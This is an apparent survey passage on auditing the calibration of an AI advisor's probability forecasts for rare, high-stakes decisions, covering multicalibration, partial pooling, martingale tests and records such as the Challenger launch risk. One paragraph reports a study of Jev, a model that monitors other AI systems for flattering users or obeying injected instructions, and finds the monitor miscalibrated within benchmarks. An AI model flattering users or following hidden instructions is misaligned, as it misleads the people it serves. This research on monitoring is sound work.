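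*Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) applies this idea to investment decisions by weighting each calibration error by how much a small change in the forecast would affect the investor's objective. That suits an investor who can buy slightly more or less of an asset. For a launch, a small change in the forecast matters only if it moves the forecast across the committee's limit, and most small changes don't.

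Zhao, Kim and colleagues proposed decision calibration in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). A forecaster is decision-calibrated if a decision maker can use its forecasts to correctly work out the average loss from her decisions, for every loss function in a chosen class and for the decision rules that would be best under those losses. If she has K actions to choose from, the number of observed outcomes needed to check for this property grows as a power of K and of the number of possible results. It does not depend on how many different forecasts the model can make, which greatly reduces the number of outcomes needed for a model that distinguishes dozens of skin diseases.

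The saving is small for a yes-or-no forecast rounded to a short list of probabilities. Zhao and colleagues also express the permitted error as a fraction of the largest possible loss. If a treaty puts $10 billion at stake, a 1% tolerance lets the expected and actual average losses differ by up to $100 million.

Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced, measures the harm from miscalibration as the most that any decision maker with payoffs in a fixed range could gain by adjusting the forecasts before acting on them. When forecasts can take any value, no finite record is enough to estimate this loss. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem becomes easier when the auditor restricts the adjustments. Let d be the largest number of forecast values that the permitted adjustments can sort into "act" and "don't act"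 in every possible way. Apart from logarithmic factors, on the order of d/ε² outcomes are enough to test the loss to within ε. Any audit needs at least on the order of √d outcomes even to detect a loss of one eighth.

If the adjustments must keep the forecasts in order, d is 1, because no such rule leads to acting at 20% but not at 50%. With ε at 0.02 and the constant set to 1, the auditor then needs 2,500 outcomes. If the auditor allows every adjustment for an advisor that uses eleven probabilities, d is 11 and the auditor needs 27,500. If the adjustments only have to be smooth, d has no upper limit, so no finite record is enough.

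Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose a measure for the same kind of ordered rule. They wanted it to protect decision makers, as ECE does, but to be as easy to estimate as the distance from calibration. Their cutoff calibration error is

$$\max_{I}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)\,\mathbf{1}\{p\in I\}\bigr]\Bigr|,$$

where I runs over all ranges of probabilities. The auditor finds the range in which the forecasts are furthest off in total, counting cases outside the range as zero.

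The earlier forecaster who says 50.1% for events that always happen and 49.9% for events that never do has a cutoff calibration error of about 0.25, because half the forecasts are above 50% and each of those is almost 50 percentage points too low. But a forecaster whose forecasts alternate between too high and too low from one value to the next has a cutoff error near zero, even if the ECE is large. Only a strange rule could exploit those errors, such as carrying an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for choices between two actions, adjusting the forecasts without reversing their order can reduce the loss from following them by at most twice the cutoff error.

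They also prove that with n outcomes and 95% confidence, the estimated cutoff error is within about 22/√n of the true one. This margin is very cautious. With 10,000 outcomes it is 0.22, although a perfectly calibrated advisor would usually show an error of about 0.008 or less by chance. With twelve outcomes it is about 6.5, which rules nothing out because the error can't exceed 1.

Decision-based measures merge forecasts that lead to the same action, so they help most when those forecasts have many different probabilities. If all twelve grave forecasts were 3%, they would already form one group. These measures also count cases equally unless the auditor adds weights, so twelve reversed forecasts barely change the scores either. Adding the weights of 10,000 fixes that but reduces the effective sample size to 14 again.

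### Losses with no typical size

A fixed weight assumes the auditor knows how bad a failure would be. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, objects that a forecaster can be calibrated about whether disasters happen and still be useless to the people who bear the losses. His example is a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall, because a fall could be enormous.

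The objection is strongest for heavy-tailed losses, where a few extreme cases make up much of the total. Let X be the loss, and suppose that above some level the chance of exceeding K is $LK^{-\alpha}$, with L constant and α above 1. An analyst who counts every loss above K as exactly K gets an expected loss of $K \times LK^{-\alpha}$. The true figure is

$$\int_K^\infty x\cdot \alpha L x^{-\alpha-1}\,dx = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,K\times LK^{-\alpha}.$$

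The analyst's figure is too low by a factor of α/(α − 1). For the pattern in which 20% of people own 80% of the land, α is about 1.16 and the factor is more than 7. If α were 1.05, the factor would be 21. For a bell curve, the factor at a 1-in-100 event is about 1.14.

If the losses from failed treaties follow the 80/20 pattern, an auditor who weights a treaty by the smallest loss that counts as failure gives it about a seventh of its proper weight. If the stakes across the record also follow this pattern, the largest few dominate the sum of squared weights. In the long run, the effective sample size then grows only as about $n^{2-2/\alpha}$, or $n^{0.28}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, so a record ten times as long has less than twice the effective sample size.

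Taleb accepts that calibration works when the payoff is yes or no, as with a single patient's survival. A crewed launch comes close, since the number of people aboard limits the deaths. But if an arms treaty fails, the result could be anything from a diplomatic dispute to a nuclear war.

The best reply comes from *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), which answers a later attack by Taleb and others on the forecasting tournaments that Philip Tetlock helped to run. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that the tournament questions concerned events with chances between about 10% and 90%, and they expect the benefit of better forecasting methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

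But they argue that precaution needs probabilities too. Governments cannot prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, and without some judgement of likelihood, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether he would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a measured track record.

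Tetlock and colleagues successfully rebut the claim that calibration is worthless for heavy-tailed losses. The expected loss is the probability of failure times the average loss if failure occurs. As long as that average is finite, a probability estimate that is ten times too low makes the estimated expected loss ten times too low, however heavy the tail. But a calibrated probability doesn't show whether the estimate of the average loss is accurate. Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking forecasters for a distribution of outcomes and scoring it according to the decision maker's priorities.

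Scores alone cannot show whether the extreme part, or tail, of such a distribution is right. For any proper score (one that rewards honest forecasts), a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) therefore propose checking the tail directly. They choose a high threshold and check whether outcomes exceed it as often as the forecasts implied. For each outcome above the threshold, they then calculate the probability the forecast gave to a smaller excess, given that the threshold was exceeded. If the forecasts describe severity correctly, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

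They tried this on 81,548 rainfall forecasts from 112 European weather stations. One statistical correction made the forecasts look reliable overall but left them badly wrong about extreme rain, because the distribution it used had too thin a tail. A correction with a heavier tail did much better on extremes, though it did not pass every formal test. The first correction was about 1% more accurate by the usual average score, so anyone choosing by that score alone would have picked it.

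The highest threshold in that study was 15 millimetres of rain in a day. Roughly 0.5% of past measurements were above that level, which would leave about 400 cases. A similar check on the advisor would need hundreds of high-stakes decisions that went wrong, with a measured loss for each.

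## The case for checking each kind of decision separately

Even if the auditor weights cases by their stakes, the audit still adds up errors across all cases that got the same forecast, so an error on treaties can cancel out an opposite error on launches. Conditional calibration prevents this by requiring the advisor to be calibrated within each kind of decision.

Suppose the advisor assigns a 20% risk of failure to each of 100 treaties and 100 launches, and 35 treaties and five launches fail. In total, 40 of the 200 decisions fail, as forecast, so the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though it is 0.15 for treaties and 0.15 for launches. A committee that accepts risks of up to 30% would sign every treaty, although the true risk is 35%. A committee that accepts risks of only up to 10% would cancel every launch, although the true risk is 5%.

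More generally, take the cases with one forecast. Let kind g make up a share $\pi_g$ of them, and let $d_g$ be the gap between its observed frequency and the forecast. The pooled gap then satisfies

$$\Bigl|\sum_g \pi_g d_g\Bigr| \le \sum_g \pi_g |d_g|,$$

and the two sides are equal only when no two gaps have opposite signs. On a given record, the pooled ECE can therefore be far below the average ECE within kinds, but never above it.

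Separate records also strengthen the 2e guarantee. If the auditor applies the guarantee's proof separately to treaties and to launches, the comparison extends to rules that depend on the kind of decision.

### Calibrated together, miscalibrated apart

A model's calibration can look better across all benchmarks together than within a single one. *Just Ask Jev* tested Jev, a commercial model that looks for misbehaviour such as flattering the user or obeying an instruction hidden in a document. The researchers compared its probabilities with recorded verdicts on 31 benchmarks, none with more than 300 cases. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 over all the benchmarks together but typically 0.168 within one.

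Chance could explain a bit less than half of the 0.168. The researchers kept Jev's probabilities and simulated outcomes 1,000 times for each benchmark as if those probabilities were perfectly calibrated. The median simulated ECE was 0.074. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, Jev's real ECE was higher than 95% of the simulated ones. A perfectly calibrated model would typically pass that threshold on one or two.

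Within a benchmark, Jev usually gave misbehaving systems higher probabilities than the others. Its errors were mostly in the overall level of its probabilities. Its average typically differed from a benchmark's rate of misbehaviour by 12.5 percentage points. It did worst on tests of social bias, where about 90% of cases counted as misbehaviour but its average probability was 35%. On those tests, the researchers' standard question described something different from what the verdicts recorded. Similarly, an advisor's idea of "serious failure" could fit launches better than treaties.

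Many of the verdicts came from AI judges, which make mistakes. But Jev's ECE was also above the chance range on six of the eight benchmarks with validated labels, so faulty verdicts are unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Multicalibration and the groups it exempts

Multicalibration is conditional calibration over a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. One launch might belong to "crewed flights", "new rockets" and "launches after a long delay". Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 to stop models from being calibrated overall but miscalibrated for particular demographic groups. The groups can also depend on what another party has just said, as they do in the agreement protocols.

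Collina and colleagues give the usual definition. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the collection of groups and $\text{ECE}_g$ is the ECE within group g, the multicalibration error is

$$\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \Pr(g)\times\text{ECE}_g,$$

where Pr(g) is the group's share of all cases. A predictor passes if this is at most a tolerance ε.

The twelve grave decisions make up about 0.12% of the advisor's 10,012 forecasts. ECE can't exceed 1, so multiplying it by that share gives at most about 0.0012. With a tolerance of 0.02, an advisor that was certain and wrong about all twelve would still pass. Any group whose share is below the tolerance would pass however large its ECE, and splitting the twelve into treaties, launches and deployments only makes the shares smaller. To hold the ECE on grave decisions to 0.05, the auditor would have to set the tolerance at about 0.00006.

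Each group's error is multiplied by its share because a small group supplies too few cases to measure its error precisely. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, instead apply the same limit on error to every group above a minimum size, without multiplying by its share. They also skip any probability that the predictor rarely states within a group. This protects a medium-sized group much better, but it still exempts the twelve grave decisions unless the minimum size is tiny.

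### Learning forecasts that are right within groups

Developers could try to build multicalibration into the advisor. Collina and colleagues describe a method that treats learning as a game against an imaginary opponent who bets on where the forecasts will go wrong. Each possible bet, or test, specifies a group and, for every probability the forecaster might state, whether that probability will be too high or too low. The opponent shifts money towards tests that have made money so far. Before each outcome, the forecaster picks its probability, with some randomness, so that the opponent can expect no profit whatever happens. Standard betting methods earn nearly as much as the best single test would have, so if the opponent makes no profit, no test can have found a large error.

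With N tests, the error after T cases is about $\sqrt{\log N/T}$, so reducing it to ε takes about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ cases. If the forecaster can state m different probabilities, each group has $2^m$ patterns of "too high" and "too low", each of which is a test, so log N grows in proportion to m. The forecaster needs about 1/ε probabilities to keep its rounding errors near ε, which brings the total to about $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases.

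*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Its hard example has roughly $1/\varepsilon$ types of case, with failure rates that rise from one type to the next by unknown amounts. The groups are chosen so that a multicalibrated forecaster has to estimate each of these increases. Each estimate takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases of the right type, and each type supplies only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the record, so the record must contain about $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases.

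Plain calibration takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, because the forecaster can estimate the overall failure rate and state it every time. The same rate holds for multicalibration if the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, since the forecaster can state the past failure rate for each combination of groups. This method needs relatively few cases, but it can dangerously understate risk. After three launches without a failure, such a forecaster would put the chance that the next one fails at 0%.

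Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement. The forecasts must be calibrated overall, and within each group the average forecast must match the average outcome. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, November 2026) derives the rates for this requirement. The table compares the rates, leaving out logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of groups.

| What the forecaster must learn | Cases needed, in order of size | With ε = 0.02 and constants of 1 |
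|---|---|---|
| Calibration | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,500 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised forecasts | $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ | 17,700 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed forecasts | $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ | 34,000 |
| Multicalibration | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 125,000 |

Randomising helps because the forecaster can round an estimate of 23% to 20% or 30% at random, with odds that keep the average at 23%. If it also spaces the permitted values carefully, the rounding error shrinks as $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$, so it needs fewer values and fewer tests. But a committee that asks twice about the same treaty could get two different answers.

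What calibrated multiaccuracy gives up is calibration at each stated probability within each group. Suppose the advisor gives half the treaties and half the launches a 10% risk, and the other halves a 30% risk. There are as many treaties as launches, and they fail at these rates:

| Stated risk | Treaties that fail | Launches that fail | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
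| Average of 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The advisor is perfectly calibrated overall, and its average stated risk is right for both treaties and launches. It therefore satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy exactly, even though every stated risk is 10 points off for the kind of decision it concerns. A committee with a 15% risk limit would sign half the treaties, believing they were safer than the rest.

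### Auditing the advisor one already has

An auditor has an easier task than a developer, because she only has to measure the errors of a given predictor. To learn the gap to within ε for one group at one stated probability, she needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases of exactly that sort. If the group makes up a share γ of the record, and that probability makes up a share ψ of the group's forecasts, then n cases contain nγψ of the right sort. She therefore needs about

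$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\gamma\psi}.$$

Shabat and colleagues prove that this is the right order, apart from a logarithmic factor, even when she checks many groups and a finite collection of predictors at once. Treaties make up 0.04% of the advisor's record. If the advisor gives a forecast of 3% in a tenth of the treaty cases, measuring the gap for those forecasts to within 5 percentage points takes a record of about 10 million cases of all kinds.

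A yes-or-no test is cheaper, but the group's share affects it in the same way. If the test needs n outcomes from a group with share π, the whole record must contain about n/π. Telling a true risk of 6% from a stated 3% took about 260 comparable outcomes, which gives these totals:

| Group | Share of the record | Total record needed |
|---|---|---|
| All grave decisions | 0.12% | 217,000 |
| Deployments | 0.05% | 521,000 |
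| Treaties | 0.04% | 651,000 |
| Launches | 0.03% | 868,000 |

Wang derives the same dependence on π for estimating ECE, so a group with 5% of the cases needs a record 20 times as long. He applies this to a medical imaging model with ten patient groups, the smallest with 5% of the cases. He calculates that estimating each group's ECE to within 0.02 would take 1.25 million labelled cases, but only about 700,000 exist. His figure is too high because it multiplies by ten for the ten groups, when the same record can be used for every group. Without that factor, the total is 125,000, plus a modest number of extra cases to allow for making ten checks.

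The factor of 1/π also assumes that the auditor takes cases as they come. A hospital with a large archive can instead select patients from a small group and look up their outcomes. The auditor can't do this for treaties if all four are already in the record. She still needs 260 treaties, and collecting more delivery dates doesn't reduce that number.

### How finely to divide the cases

Even "treaties" may be too broad a group. An auditor could narrow it to arms treaties, then to arms treaties between nuclear powers, then to those with on-site inspections. Each step leaves fewer cases, but they are more alike. This is the reference class problem. The frequency an auditor measures depends on how the cases are grouped, and a group narrow enough to fit the decision perfectly contains only that decision.

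The number of cases per group falls quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features divide the 10,000 routine forecasts into 1,024 groups of about ten cases each. Four such features divide the twelve grave decisions into 16 groups, so at least four groups would be empty.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended in 1949 using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The advice is sensible, but how to apply it depends on what counts as reliable. If reliable statistics must distinguish 6% from 3%, none of the twelve kinds of grave decision qualifies, and neither do all twelve combined.

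Multicalibration partly solves this problem, because the groups can overlap. The auditor can require calibration for new rockets and for crewed flights without requiring it for crewed flights of new rockets, which are much rarer. But the advisor can then be wrong about that combination. Suppose it gives every launch a 20% risk of failure. Crewed flights of new rockets and uncrewed flights of old ones fail 30% of the time, while the other two combinations fail 10% of the time. If the four combinations are equally common, the forecasts are calibrated for new rockets, old rockets, crewed flights and uncrewed flights, but the forecast for crewed flights of new rockets is 10 percentage points too low.

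### Partial pooling

An auditor can use a hierarchical model to estimate the advisor's error on each kind of decision while still using evidence from the other kinds, which statisticians call partial pooling. Her estimate for treaties, for example, is based partly on treaties and partly on other decisions, and it relies more on treaties as their number grows.

Let x be the observed gap between frequency and forecast among n treaties, and let μ be the advisor's average gap over all kinds of decision. The true gaps for different kinds vary around μ with a standard deviation of τ, and a single outcome has variance $s^2$. The auditor estimates the true gap for treaties as wx + (1 − w)μ. The expected squared error of this estimate is

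$$w^2\,\frac{s^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\tau^2.$$

The first term is chance variation in a few treaties, and the second is the cost of treating treaties like other decisions. Their sum is smallest at

$$w = \frac{n}{n + s^2/\tau^2}.$$

Suppose the advisor gave all twelve grave decisions a 10% risk, so $s^2$ is about 0.09. Its record on many other kinds of decision shows that it understates risk by 2 points on average, with τ equal to 5 points. Then $s^2/\tau^2$ is 36, and four treaties get a weight of 4/40, or 0.1. If two of the four treaties failed and everything else went well, the estimated risks are:

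| Kind | Failures | Separate record | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 0 of 5 | 0% | 12% | 10.5% |
| Treaties | 2 of 4 | 50% | 12% | 15.8% |
| Launches | 0 of 3 | 0% | 12% | 11.1% |

The partly pooled figures are much more believable than 0% and 50%. For treaties, the estimate is typically off by 15 points with a separate record, 5 with full pooling and 4.7 with partial pooling. But the four treaties contribute only the improvement from 5 to 4.7. Most of the estimate comes from other decisions, and it would take 36 treaties for their own record to get half the weight.

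The answer also depends heavily on τ, and three kinds of grave decision with twelve outcomes are far too few to estimate it. Jev's results suggest that 5 points may be too low. If its gaps on different benchmarks follow a bell curve, a median gap of 12.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 18, including some noise. With τ at 18 points, the four treaties get a weight of 0.59 and the estimated risk rises from 16% to 34%. When kinds differ this much, a few cases of the kind being judged are useful. For Jev, using ten labelled cases per benchmark to choose a cut-off raised the median F1 score, which penalises both missed misbehaviour and false alarms, from 0.71 to 0.79. On the benchmarks with validated labels, though, the new cut-off did slightly worse than the default.

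Partial pooling assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing any outcomes, the auditor has no reason to expect a larger gap for treaties than for delivery dates or sales figures. Critics of average guarantees reject this assumption because they expect errors to grow with the stakes. If they are right, pulling the treaty estimate towards the routine average hides part of the error that the audit was meant to find. The auditor could let the average gap depend on the stakes, but she would have to estimate that relationship from the same twelve outcomes.

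## Whether one-off decisions can share a single record

With partial pooling, an auditor can use an advisor's record on launches to assess its forecasts about treaties, but only if she assumes that its errors on the two are related. Another test avoids this assumption by adding up the gaps between forecasts and outcomes. If the advisor's probabilities are right, the gaps should largely cancel over any mixture of events, and probability theory gives the size of the total to expect from chance. The auditor can therefore judge a record in which no two events are alike. Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that a committee can learn much about its next decision from a pass.

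### A test for unlike events

Suppose the advisor had put the chance of success at 95% for four of the twelve grave decisions, 80% for another four and 60% for the rest. No group of four is large enough to check by itself. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability for decision i, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the forecast is right, the gap $y_i-p_i$ averages zero and has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$, whether the decision concerns a rocket or a treaty. The variances add up, so

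$$Z=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

approximately follows a standard bell curve once there are enough forecasts. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, trace the result to a 1993 paper by Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid.

The events don't have to be independent either. If the advisor's fifth forecast properly accounts for how the fourth decision turned out, the fifth gap averages zero whatever the fourth one was, so the two gaps are uncorrelated. Mathematicians call a running total a martingale when each new step averages zero whatever came before, as with a gambler's winnings in a series of fair games.

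For the twelve decisions, the expected number of successes is 4 × (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60) = 9.4. The variance is 4 × (0.0475 + 0.16 + 0.24) = 1.79, which gives a standard deviation of 1.34. The 5% threshold is 1.645 standard deviations below 9.4, at about 7.2, so the auditor rejects the forecasts if seven or fewer decisions succeed.

With only twelve cases, the bell curve is a rough approximation. By an exact calculation, an advisor whose forecast probabilities were correct would get seven or fewer successes 8.2% of the time, and six or fewer 1.9% of the time. An auditor who accepts at most 5% false alarms can therefore flag the advisor only at six or fewer successes. If the true chances were 70%, 60% and 50%, she would flag it only a third of the time.

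The martingale argument fails if the advisor has to make new forecasts before it learns how the old ones turned out. One mistaken assumption can then cause errors in several forecasts at once. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation would rise from 1.34 to 1.89, and seven successes would be unremarkable.

A plain total can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose three of the four 95% forecasts fail and everything else succeeds. Nine successes is almost exactly what the advisor predicted, yet three failures among four such forecasts would happen by chance about once in 2,000 records. The auditor can guard against this by multiplying each gap by a weight that she fixes before the outcome. The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a weight of $1-2p_i$ in 1986, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives his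 statistic as

$$z=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)(1-2p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1-2p_i)^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

The weight comes from the Brier score. The squared error $(y_i-p_i)^2$ differs from its expected value by $(y_i-p_i)(1-2p_i)$, so the statistic measures whether the advisor's Brier score is worse than expected if its forecasts were correct. A gap on a 95% forecast gets four and a half times as much weight as one on a 60% forecast, and a gap on a 50% forecast gets none. In the example with nine successes, the plain Z is −0.3, but Spiegelhalter's z is about 2.6, well beyond the usual limit.

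Lai and colleagues object that Spiegelhalter's hypothesis is unrealistic, because no forecaster gets every probability exactly right. Given a long enough record, any forecaster will fail the test, and the result won't show how far off the forecasts were. But with twelve decisions, badly wrong forecasts will often pass.

### Records of intelligence forecasts

Several researchers have pooled forecasts about wars, elections and weapons programmes, which are about as varied as the high-stakes decisions an auditor would examine. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reviews the main sets of forecasts and adds a large set of his own from officials at four military colleges.

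| Forecasters | Judgments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian intelligence analysts | 1,514 | Underconfident |
| US intelligence estimates on nuclear proliferation | 199 | Overconfident at first, better later |
| US intelligence analysts on mixed subjects | 99 | Overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others |
| Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project | Nearly 1 million | Events given 95% happened about 85% of the time |
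| Officials from NATO allies and partners | 63,130 | Statements given 90% were true 57% of the time |

The largest datasets contain less evidence than their size suggests, because many people answered the same questions. The 63,130 judgments came from 1,894 officials but covered just over 250 questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* draws on more than 150,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament, but they concerned only 199 events. Repeated answers to one question show how people differ, but they are much weaker evidence of how often events surprise everyone. For that purpose, the tournament's sample size is closer to 199.

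Friedman's results are the best evidence that a forecaster's miscalibration can carry over from one subject to another. All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident, and their answers were overconfident in virtually any subset of the questions. The average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 that comes from answering 50% every time. Officials who read for two minutes about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not. If the same habit of mind causes errors on Russian ceasefires and on NATO budgets, an auditor can learn about that habit from forecasts on either subject.

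But most of the questions were about facts that the officials could have looked up, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials answered quickly and had nothing at stake. Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition, which is only one part of a real decision.

The Canadian record is much closer to what an auditor would want. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored every numerical forecast they could from about six years of a government unit's reports on the Middle East and Africa. Analysts had written the forecasts for policymakers and had to defend them to their managers. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% 94% of the time and explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasting.

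Outside experts had also rated each forecast's importance for policy, and accuracy did not fall as importance rose. The analysts separated events from non-events about equally well on more and less important forecasts, though they were somewhat more underconfident on the important ones. A later study of the same kind, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts and found the analysts as skilful on the key judgments in their reports as on the rest. These results are evidence against the view that errors are concentrated in high-stakes questions.

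The important forecasts still differed from the advisor's 3% in two ways. First, the Canadian analysts could choose from only nine probabilities, and the lowest above zero was 10%, so their record cannot show whether they could tell a 3% risk from a 1% or a 6% one. Tetlock and his colleagues concede a similar limit for tournament questions. Second, Mandel and Barnes did not score conditional judgments, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", which made up about 15% of the judgments in the reports. A committee needs a forecast of that form, about what will happen if it goes ahead.

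### From a good total to one forecast

A pass is weak evidence about any single forecast in the record. Suppose one of the four 95% forecasts should have been 40%, and the other eleven forecasts were right. The expected number of successes falls from 9.4 to 8.85, and the chance of six or fewer rises only from 1.9% to 5.1%. The test would miss this error about 19 times in 20, although a committee that relied on the forecast would have taken a 60% risk of failure thinking it was 5%.

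Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, examines how far a longer record can determine the probability of each event. He considers forecasts for a sequence of events that may be of different types, without assuming that the events have true probabilities. He requires the forecasts to be calibrated within every subset of cases that someone could pick in advance from the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. If two forecasters use the same information and both meet this standard, their forecasts must converge as the sequence grows.

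This result is remarkable because it derives nearly unique probabilities from frequencies alone. But it holds only in the limit. A forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still meet the standard, so the theorem doesn't settle the probability for any one case, whether an advisor faces twelve grave decisions or twelve thousand. The probabilities also depend on the information used, and a forecaster with richer information would have different ones.

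Dawid suggests that a forecaster whose forecasts have passed a suitable set of tests deserves "some limited confidence" about the next case, and that one whose forecasts have failed deserves none. The pooled test is therefore much more useful for rejecting an advisor than for approving one. If the advisor expected 9.4 successes in the twelve decisions and there were only six, that would be a good reason to distrust its 3%, however little the decisions had in common. Nine successes would not show whether the 3% is one of its better forecasts.

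Collina and colleagues are equally doubtful about single probabilities. They consider it unclear whether the probability that JD Vance will win the 2028 US presidential election is even a coherent idea, and nobody can repeat the election to check it. They therefore choose tests that true probabilities would pass and that are sufficient for the intended use. This works for a user with many decisions to make, because a test of averages can then be sufficient.

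If events have true probabilities, the expected squared error is r(1 − r) + (r − p)², as in the proof of the agreement theorem, where r is now the true probability of the event and p the stated one. The first term is due to chance and the second to the advisor's error. The auditor wants the second term, but she can't separate the two from a single outcome. If she had two cases with the same r, she could estimate the first term, because half the squared difference between their outcomes averages r(1 − r). Lai and colleagues assume groups of at least two such cases when they estimate how far forecasts are from the true probabilities. An auditor of one-off decisions that are unlike one another has no such groups.

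When she compares two forecasters on the same events, however, the chance term is the same for both and drops out. Suppose the advisor gives each of the twelve decisions a 90% chance of success and the committee's own expert gives each 70%. If 90% is right, the advisor has an 89% chance of finishing with the better Brier score. If 70% is right, the expert has a 75% chance of doing so. Twelve unlike outcomes are fairly good evidence about which of two such forecasters to prefer, though they can't show that either is good enough. A committee that must rely on somebody may find this comparison more useful than a separate verdict on each forecaster.

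### Decisions without a fixed question

The forecasts so far have had clear questions, but Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that important decisions often lack them. They criticize trust calibration, the effort to make people's trust in an AI system match how trustworthy it is. They accept it for "small-world" problems, in which people can list the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences. In a "large-world" problem, some of these are unknown or cannot be known, and working out what to decide is most of the work.

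Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no shelter, slips and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about length, but length was the wrong question, and waiting or turning back might have been better than taking either path. An audit of the tool's statements about distance would have found no errors. Benk and Sokol add that an AI system may change its user's goals during the conversation, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

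This argument shows that good forecasts are not enough for a good decision, but it is weaker as an objection to auditing the forecasts themselves. A government can't say in advance everything that a treaty might lead to, but it can ask whether a signatory will withdraw within ten years and record the advisor's answer. Benk and Sokol consider the reply that researchers could formalise such decisions better, with known payoffs and a best possible choice to compare against. They answer that this works only once the problem is already settled. Their warning applies to the advisor's 3% chance of "serious failure", because the figure can be no clearer than someone's definition of that phrase.

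### Launches

Launches should be the easiest of the three kinds to audit, because the outcome is usually clear within days and one vehicle may fly many times. Yet before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman reported these estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

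The dispute was partly about which rockets to count. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might lower it to 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman pointed out that the officials appealed to history themselves after rejecting the historical record.

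The first 24 shuttle flights all returned safely, which slightly favoured the managers' estimate, because 24 safe flights in a row are 1.27 times as likely at their risk of 1 in 100,000 as at the engineers' 1 in 100. Challenger was then lost on the 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. That loss was a thousand times as likely at the engineers' figure, so the full record of 25 flights favoured their estimate by a factor of nearly 800. A single outcome settled the argument because the two estimates were so far apart.

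The full record of the Space Shuttle programme could not settle smaller disagreements about its risk. NASA's *Space Shuttle* page counts 135 missions from 1981 to 2011, and two of them, the 25th and the 113th, ended with the loss of the crew. The probability of that sequence differs by less than 4% across three quite different assumptions: a constant risk of 1 in 50, a constant risk of 1 in 100, or a risk of 1 in 10 for the first 25 flights and 1 in 100 afterwards. Thirty years of flights therefore cannot show whether the early crews faced a risk of 1% or 10%.

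The third assumption matters because the shuttle kept changing. A NASA study, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), reconstructed the risk at different dates and found that it changed in steps, not in the smooth decline engineers usually expect as a system matures. It could also rise, for instance when managers traded safety margin for performance. Flights of the same vehicle were therefore less comparable than they looked.

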